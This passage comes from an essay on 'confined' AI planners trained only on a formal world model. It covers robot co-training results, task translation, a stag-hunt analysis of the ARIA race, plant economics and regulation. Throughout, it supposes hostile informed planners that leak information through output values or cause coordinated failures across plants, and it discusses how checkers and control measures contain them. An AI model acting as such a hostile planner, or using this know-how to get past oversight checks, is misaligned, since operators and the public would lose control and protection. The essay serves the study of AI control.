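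Other experiments start from a web-pretrained model and vary only whether its robot training includes more web data. The largest, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), compared 89 policies in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones. Adding questions and answers about images made no significant difference on tasks that the robot data already covered, but it substantially improved success on new tasks, in scenes with altered lighting and textures, and with instructions about unfamiliar objects. The best policy, which also learned from human videos and data from other robots, succeeded in 72.6 percent of simulated trials on new tasks.

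*π0.5* (2025), about a robot that tidies homes, reports the same contrast. Trained without web data, the robot did about as well at tasks such as putting dishes in a sink or making a bed in rooms it had never seen. It did significantly worse when someone asked for an object from a category missing from its robot data. The household test used only ten trials per task, so it could have missed a small loss. Removing the data from other kinds of robots hurt performance on both familiar and unfamiliar objects.

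A robot model can learn movements from simulation and objects from web images. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *GraspVLA*, generated a billion frames of simulated grasping and trained a model on them together with labelled web images. The model had to draw a box around the target in both kinds of image, and in the simulated ones it then had to work out the grasp. A real robot arm running the model grasped 93.3 percent of objects from categories in the simulation, and did equally well on categories that appeared only in the web images, such as chargers and swimming goggles. An earlier robot model, π0, trained on the same simulated grasps, grasped 80 percent of objects from the simulated categories but only 40 percent from the others.

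Each of these figures comes from 30 trials. Because both models began with web-pretrained parts, the difference between them shows the value of linking web images to grasping, not of web data in general. *CogACT2* (2026) also found that images helped more when used to train the part of the network that produces actions than when used for language training.

Tian, Yang and colleagues report in *InternData-A1* that synthetic data alone can match the strongest real-robot dataset for training such models. This is encouraging for confinement because it suggests models can learn movement skills without real-world data. But learning to recognize the object they need to move is harder if the simulator has never contained it.

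The comparisons suggest that outside knowledge adds little to the final result when the world model contains everything relevant, practice takes few resources, and the task resembles the training. It adds much more when a system meets objects, scenes or instructions that its own training did not cover. The evidence that outside knowledge can add little is strongest in Go and geometry, because the robots trained without extra web data still started from web-pretrained models.

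A fair test would give a confined planner and a pretrained one the same world model and the same total computing power, including pretraining. AlphaGeometry 2 comes closest. None of the experiments involved an industrial plant, but a cooling network has numerical inputs, a graded score and as much simulated practice as the engineers' computing budget allows. Confinement would probably cause only a modest loss of ability there for plans built from parts already in the model, provided that scoring a plan takes seconds rather than hours.

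### Understanding loosely stated tasks

People rarely state a task in the terms a world model uses. The home robot in *π0.5* turns a command such as "clean the bedroom" into steps such as picking up a pillow. A version trained without web data was significantly worse at choosing the steps. GPT-4 has broad knowledge but no robot training, and the results were worst of all when it chose the steps, even with a description of the task and a list of common commands. The full model did better when it chose its own steps than when a human expert chose them.

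Language about objects causes similar difficulty, because a planner that has practised only on pump schedules would not know what a brush is. In the tests by Lin, Arora and colleagues, a robot had to work out that "writing tools" meant pens and that a handle with soft bristles was a brush. *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) also credits joint training on images and text for its robot's ability to follow instructions involving abstract concepts.

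A confined planner may not need to understand ordinary language. Guaranteed safe AI already requires a formal safety specification, so people can also have the task translated into formal language before it reaches the planner. For AlphaGeometry 2, researchers translated several dozen problems by hand and showed them to Gemini as examples. They then asked Gemini to translate each new problem five times and combine the results. It succeeded with 33 of the 44 problems that the formal language could express, leaving 11 for people to translate. Gemini's broad knowledge of language helped to state the problems, while the system's engine still checked every proof.

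A manager at the cooling plant might ask for the building to stay comfortable tonight without wasting power. An outside language model could turn this request into a temperature range and a limit on energy use, and an engineer could easily check both. The numbers could still carry a few bits of information about the valve, so the engineers would have to restrict which values the model could choose or count the numbers as a possible leak.

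Translation is much harder for a household robot, because the formal language would need a term for anything that someone might ask the robot to fetch. An outside vision system could instead send the planner the coordinates of a box around the object, as in the first stage of GraspVLA. But at ten bits for each of its four coordinates, the box could carry 40 bits, far more than any realistic limit on harm allows. It also wouldn't indicate whether the object was fragile, which both the planner and the checker would need to take into account.

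### Writing more into the model

A confined planner can use only the knowledge in the world model, so people have to put everything it needs there. Deng and colleagues assembled 10,680 digital objects in 240 categories, and their simulation ran on 160 graphics processors for ten days. They still relied on web images for objects such as towels. A confined version would also need a model of each of those objects, including how a towel folds when a gripper lifts it.

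In geometry, covering more kinds of problems required work on every part of the system. The first AlphaGeometry could not handle statements about moving points, such as the claim that one point stays on a fixed circle while another moves along a line. To include them, the researchers had to extend the formal language and change the data generator to record which points control the movement of others. Inequalities and the missing techniques would need similar work. A pretrained model may have read about all of them, but it could not have used them in a proof until someone added them to the engine.

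Dalrymple's 2022 design would give most of this labour to AI modellers and leave people to review the results. The modellers could also supply some of the ideas that confinement prevents the planner from suggesting. Suppose the coolant's freezing point always limits the confined planner's best winter schedule. The engineers could ask a modeller what might lower that point, learn about the additive, test it, and write it into the model. The planner could then use the additive in its schedules, and the checker would have the same information about it. This works only when somebody notices the obstacle and asks about it, and people still have to review every addition.

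Some improvements to a model recover lost ability without adding any facts about the world. AlphaGeometry 2, for example, uses a symbolic engine rewritten with a better algorithm and in a faster programming language. The rewrite cut the average running time on 25 difficult problems from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4. A planner that can score 342 times as many plans in the same time gains as much as it would from 8.4 bits of guidance, but it doesn't learn facts such as where a valve sticks.

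## Whether competition rules out confined planners

Even a modest loss of ability could end confinement if everyone who confines their planner loses business or power to someone who doesn't. In an appendix to his 2024 thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple analyses this kind of competition as a game between two players, which could be countries or companies, who each choose either a safe design or mainstream AI. His safe design is the gatekeeper arrangement with a pretrained planner. Extending the game to confined planners is fairly simple, because confinement would change only a few of its numbers.

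### The game in ARIA's thesis

The players are racing to develop powerful AI, and their payoffs run from 0 to 1. An accident gives both players 0. A player who wins the race with mainstream AI and has no accident gets 1, and the loser gets 0.1. Dalrymple puts the chance of an accident at 50 percent if mainstream AI wins and 0.6 percent if a safe design wins. Players who make the same choice are equally likely to win. If only one player chooses the safe design, that player wins 5 percent of the time.

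Winning with a safe design and no accident is worth α. In that case the loser gets at least 99 percent of α, because Dalrymple expects such designs to serve many parties. The payoff α is less than 1 because a player with a safe design holds its AI back for T years, until the most dangerous period is over. During those years it earns only a share α₀ of what mainstream AI would have earned, and afterwards it earns the full amount.

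Later earnings count for less. Dalrymple discounts them at 5.33 percent a year, the US federal funds rate when he wrote, so each year of delay multiplies their value by γ = 1/1.0533. Earnings after year T then make up a fraction γᵀ of the total value, which gives

α = γᵀ + α₀(1 − γᵀ)

To represent a successful programme, he set T at 10 years and α₀ at 16.9 percent. γ¹⁰ is about 0.595, so α is 0.595 + 0.169 × 0.405, or about 66 percent. These values give one player the following expected payoffs.

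| This player's choice | Other player chooses safe design | Other player chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Most of the 0.51, for example, comes from the 95 percent chance of winning with mainstream AI. Those wins are worth 0.5 on average because half of them end in an accident. The rest of the 0.51 comes from the 5 percent chance of losing to a safe design.

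With these payoffs, each player does best by matching the other's choice. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* gives each hunter 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. A hunter who cooperates alone gets nothing, while the other gets 2. If both expect cooperation, neither gains by switching, and the same is true if both expect no cooperation.

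A lower α turns the game into a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both players would be better off if both chose safe design, but each gains by choosing mainstream AI whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, illustrates this with two countries that can each build nuclear weapons at a cost of 1. A country that gets them first can take 2 from its rival, so building alone gains it 1. If both build, each loses 1, but a country that refrains while its rival builds loses 2.

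If α is lower still, the game is a *deadlock*. Both players then prefer a race where both use mainstream AI to a world where both use safe designs, so even a binding agreement would not appeal to them.

If Dalrymple's other numbers are unchanged, the game is a stag hunt when α is above about 50.5 percent and a deadlock when α is below about 28 percent. The next table gives α for several combinations of T and α₀.

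| α₀ | T = 10 years | T = 15 years | T = 20 years | T = 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.5%, stag hunt | 45.9%, dilemma | 35.4%, dilemma | 21.1%, deadlock |
| 5% | 61.5%, stag hunt | 48.6%, dilemma | 38.6%, dilemma | 25.0%, deadlock |
| 16.9% | 66.3%, stag hunt | 55.0%, stag hunt | 46.3%, dilemma | 34.4%, dilemma |

In 2024 Dalrymple thought that people expected safe design to take 30 years and keep 3 percent of the value in the meantime, which makes the game a deadlock. According to the thesis, a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 percent, which makes it a stag hunt, so the programme's purpose was partly to change minds. Its stated target of less than 15 years and more than 5 percent is slightly too loose to guarantee a stag hunt, because the formula requires about 8.6 percent at 15 years.

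The result also depends heavily on the 50 percent accident risk. Dalrymple chose that figure as the least confident one available and did not estimate it from evidence. If the players put the risk of mainstream AI below about 34 percent, as many people who worry about AI would, the game is a prisoner's dilemma even with α at 66 percent.

### What confinement would change

A confined planner would probably earn less than a pretrained one while the restriction lasts, which lowers α₀. But with T at 10 years, most of the value comes after those ten years, so even if α₀ fell to zero, α would be 59.5 percent and the game would still be a stag hunt.

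But cooperation would need more trust if α₀ were zero. In the first table, a player who chooses safe design gains about 0.15 if the other player does the same and loses about 0.20 if not, so safe design is the better choice only if the other player is at least 57 percent likely to choose it too. With α₀ at zero, the gain falls to about 0.08 and the required likelihood rises to 70 percent.

Confinement could also lengthen T, because the world model would need extra work. The game remains a stag hunt as long as T is below about 17 years if α₀ is 16.9 percent, or about 13 years if α₀ is zero.

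The formula assumes that the restriction ends. If planners had to stay confined indefinitely, α would equal α₀, and cooperation would be stable only if confined planners kept more than half the value of mainstream AI. The results from Go and geometry are little evidence of whether they could do that across an entire economy. Confinement is therefore far easier to defend in a worldwide race if it is temporary.

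Confinement may also make accidents less likely, which would offset some of the loss. Suppose a safe design has a 5 percent accident risk with an informed planner, and confinement lowers it to the 0.6 percent that Dalrymple assumes. If both players choose safe design, confinement is worthwhile as long as α stays above about 63.4 percent, which is about 4.4 percent below its original value of 66.3 percent. With T at 10 years, α₀ could then fall from 16.9 to about 9.6 percent.

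Rivals would also find confinement hard to verify. Dalrymple wanted countries and companies to check proof certificates from one another's AI systems, but these certificates don't show what a planner learned in training. Rivals who agreed to use only confined planners would also have to inspect one another's training records, which few AI companies would want to share.

### ARIA's change of course

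ARIA had set aside £18 million of its £59 million programme for a non-profit that would develop the machine-learning part. It had offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to prepare full proposals. In November 2025 it cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think ARIA would probably not choose any of the teams. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable because he now expected many of the necessary abilities "to come online soon by default".

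The cancelled work would have adapted pretrained models, so ARIA was not rejecting confined planners. But Dalrymple's reasoning is an even stronger argument against them. An operator with a pretrained planner can switch to a better one whenever a company releases it, while a confined planner improves only if somebody pays for more training, a better training method or a better world model. Faster progress in mainstream AI also lowers α₀, because the same earnings from a confined planner become a smaller share of what mainstream AI would earn.

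But some of that progress would help confinement. ARIA plans to release its formal tools as open source, partly so that frontier companies can train models on them. Models that become better at formal modelling and proof could shorten T by writing a confined planner's world model and checking its plans, as long as their other knowledge stayed out of the planner's training.

In the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. Its current funding call is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will attack the software after each eight-week cycle of work. Ammann does not use the stag hunt to justify the change, but the change is consistent with it, because a player who no longer expects others to cooperate does better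 by preparing for that outcome.

One of Ammann's open questions is whether frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". Confinement is less necessary if they do, because informed planners are then less likely to be hostile. Otherwise, the plans that most need checking would come from the same broad systems that made ARIA's machine-learning work seem redundant.

### The case that broad planners are unavoidable

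Broad planners are cheaper because a company can pretrain one model and sell it to thousands of customers, whereas each industrial plant would need its own confined planner. But guaranteed safe AI already needs a world model of each plant for the checker, so confinement adds only the cost of training the planner and writing down the knowledge that pretraining would have supplied.

Most current uses of AI also depend on knowledge of the real world. People ask for help with essays, software and medical questions, and no formal model covers all of that. If every AI system had to be confined, people would have to give up nearly everything they now use AI for, and a country that imposed this rule would fall behind others in science and defence.

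In Briefly's *'World may not have time' to prepare for AI safety risks*, Dalrymple himself warns that nobody can assume advanced AI systems are reliable, and that the science needed to make them reliable is unlikely to arrive in time "given the economic pressure".

A plant may end up with broad AI that its operator never chose. Manufacturers of industrial equipment have begun to build AI into their devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. An operator could install a confined planner and later find that a new pump controller uses recommendations from a language model in the manufacturer's data centre.

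These are good reasons to expect that companies will build broad planners and that many people will use them, but they do not show that every operator must. In ARIA's game, a player who chooses safe design when the other does not nearly always loses the race, and an accident by the winner harms both players. A cooling plant's situation is different because an accident caused by a competitor's planner would not damage the plant.

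### What one plant can require

The operator of a single plant or power grid can insist on a confined planner whatever others build. A grid operator usually has no rival in its own area, so no competitor can undercut it. A factory does have competitors, but if energy is a small part of its costs, a slightly worse cooling schedule adds little to them.

At some sites, a broad planner may not be a realistic competitor. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple looked for applications where unreliability was keeping AI out and where engineers could use an existing method of control for comparison. A confined planner at such a site only has to beat the existing method. It would then meet his condition that a safe system be "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives".

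Whether an operator would adopt confinement voluntarily is less certain. Suppose the cooling plant spends £10 million a year on energy, and an informed planner would save 10 percent of that and a confined one 8 percent. Confinement then costs the operator £200,000 a year. If a burst pipe costs £20 million, confinement saves money overall only if it lowers the yearly risk of a burst by more than one percentage point.

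Suppose also that the world model has a 5 percent chance of being unsound, as in one row of the earlier risk table, and that the plant follows one plan all year. The risk of a burst is then 5 percent with a hostile informed planner, zero with a protective one and about 0.08 percent with a confined one. Under these assumptions, confinement saves the operator money only if the informed planner has more than a 22 percent chance of being hostile, and few operators would buy a planner they thought that likely to be hostile.

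If a burst also does £180 million of damage to the plant's neighbours, confinement is worthwhile for everyone together when the chance of hostility is above about 4 percent. But the operator has little reason to count the neighbours' losses unless the law makes it pay for them. Without such a law, operators would choose confinement too rarely.

They would also tend to ignore the danger of many failures at once. A hostile informed planner running 100 plants could burst pipes at all of them on the same night. Confined planners would have to guess where the fault is at each plant, and if the faults lie in different places, they are very unlikely to guess right everywhere. If all the plants share a fault, 100 identical confined planners could still all hit it at once by chance, but engineers can reduce that risk by training each planner with different random numbers.

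A confined planner is harder to justify where its plant has opponents. Electricity traders with broad planners might learn to predict a confined grid controller's actions and profit from them, and hackers might exploit equipment faults that its world model leaves out. Widening the world model to cover such attacks would help, but as usual, more good plans would be rejected. Confining one plant's planner also doesn't prevent a broad planner from causing a disaster somewhere else.

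### What laws and standards require

Laws could make operators liable for damage they would otherwise ignore, or require confinement outright. Recent official rules and guidance on AI in infrastructure and aviation mostly concern how people use AI and the quality of its training data. They do not limit how much a controller may know about the world.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes closest to such a limit. It is non-binding advice that the American cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, about operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment works. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. Their concern is unreliability and invented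 answers, not hidden knowledge.

CISA and its partners also describe an arrangement that resembles confinement. Operators typically run small predictive models close to the machinery, to detect faults or balance loads, and language models in the business offices, perhaps on data exported from the plant. A narrow planner for the machinery would therefore be close to existing practice.

Some of the agencies' advice on contracts would help too. They suggest that operators demand details of any AI in the equipment they buy, ask whether it can run without a constant internet connection, and keep the power to switch it off. They also suggest a policy on whether suppliers may train AI on the plant's data. The agencies want to protect trade secrets, but such a policy could also keep the old maintenance report out of the next pretrained model. However, they list dependence on synthetic data among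 the risks to manage, which counts against a confined planner because it learns only from such data.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, including some in critical infrastructure, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*. These duties are not yet in force. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026. The duties for this group now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

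*GPAI integration*, an unofficial compliance guide by Standard Intelligence, lists the requirements for training data under Article 10 of the Act as documentation, completeness, representativeness and an assessment of bias. It warns that a company building on another firm's general-purpose model cannot inspect or reproduce that model's training data, and so cannot meet these requirements for the pretraining stage. The maker of a confined planner could document all of the planner's training data, because it comes entirely from the world model. The Act may therefore give confinement a small advantage without requiring it, although the completeness requirement could also encourage companies to use more data.

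Aviation regulators' AI proposals do not yet cover planners of this kind. The EU's aviation safety agency published its first proposal on AI in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, and the agency expects to add reinforcement learning and generative models later.

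None of these documents restricts a controller's training to a world model. Nuclear regulations, grid codes, international engineering standards and procurement contracts may contain stricter terms.

An operator could write such a restriction into a contract without waiting for a law. The contract could require the supplier to start from random parameters, let the training program read only the world model, and hand over the program and its random numbers. The operator could then rerun the training on a sealed computer and check that it produced exactly the same planner. This would be affordable for networks as small as those in Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, but not for a frontier model. A match would rule out secret pretraining, but engineers would still have to read the program to check that nobody had written facts about the valve into it.
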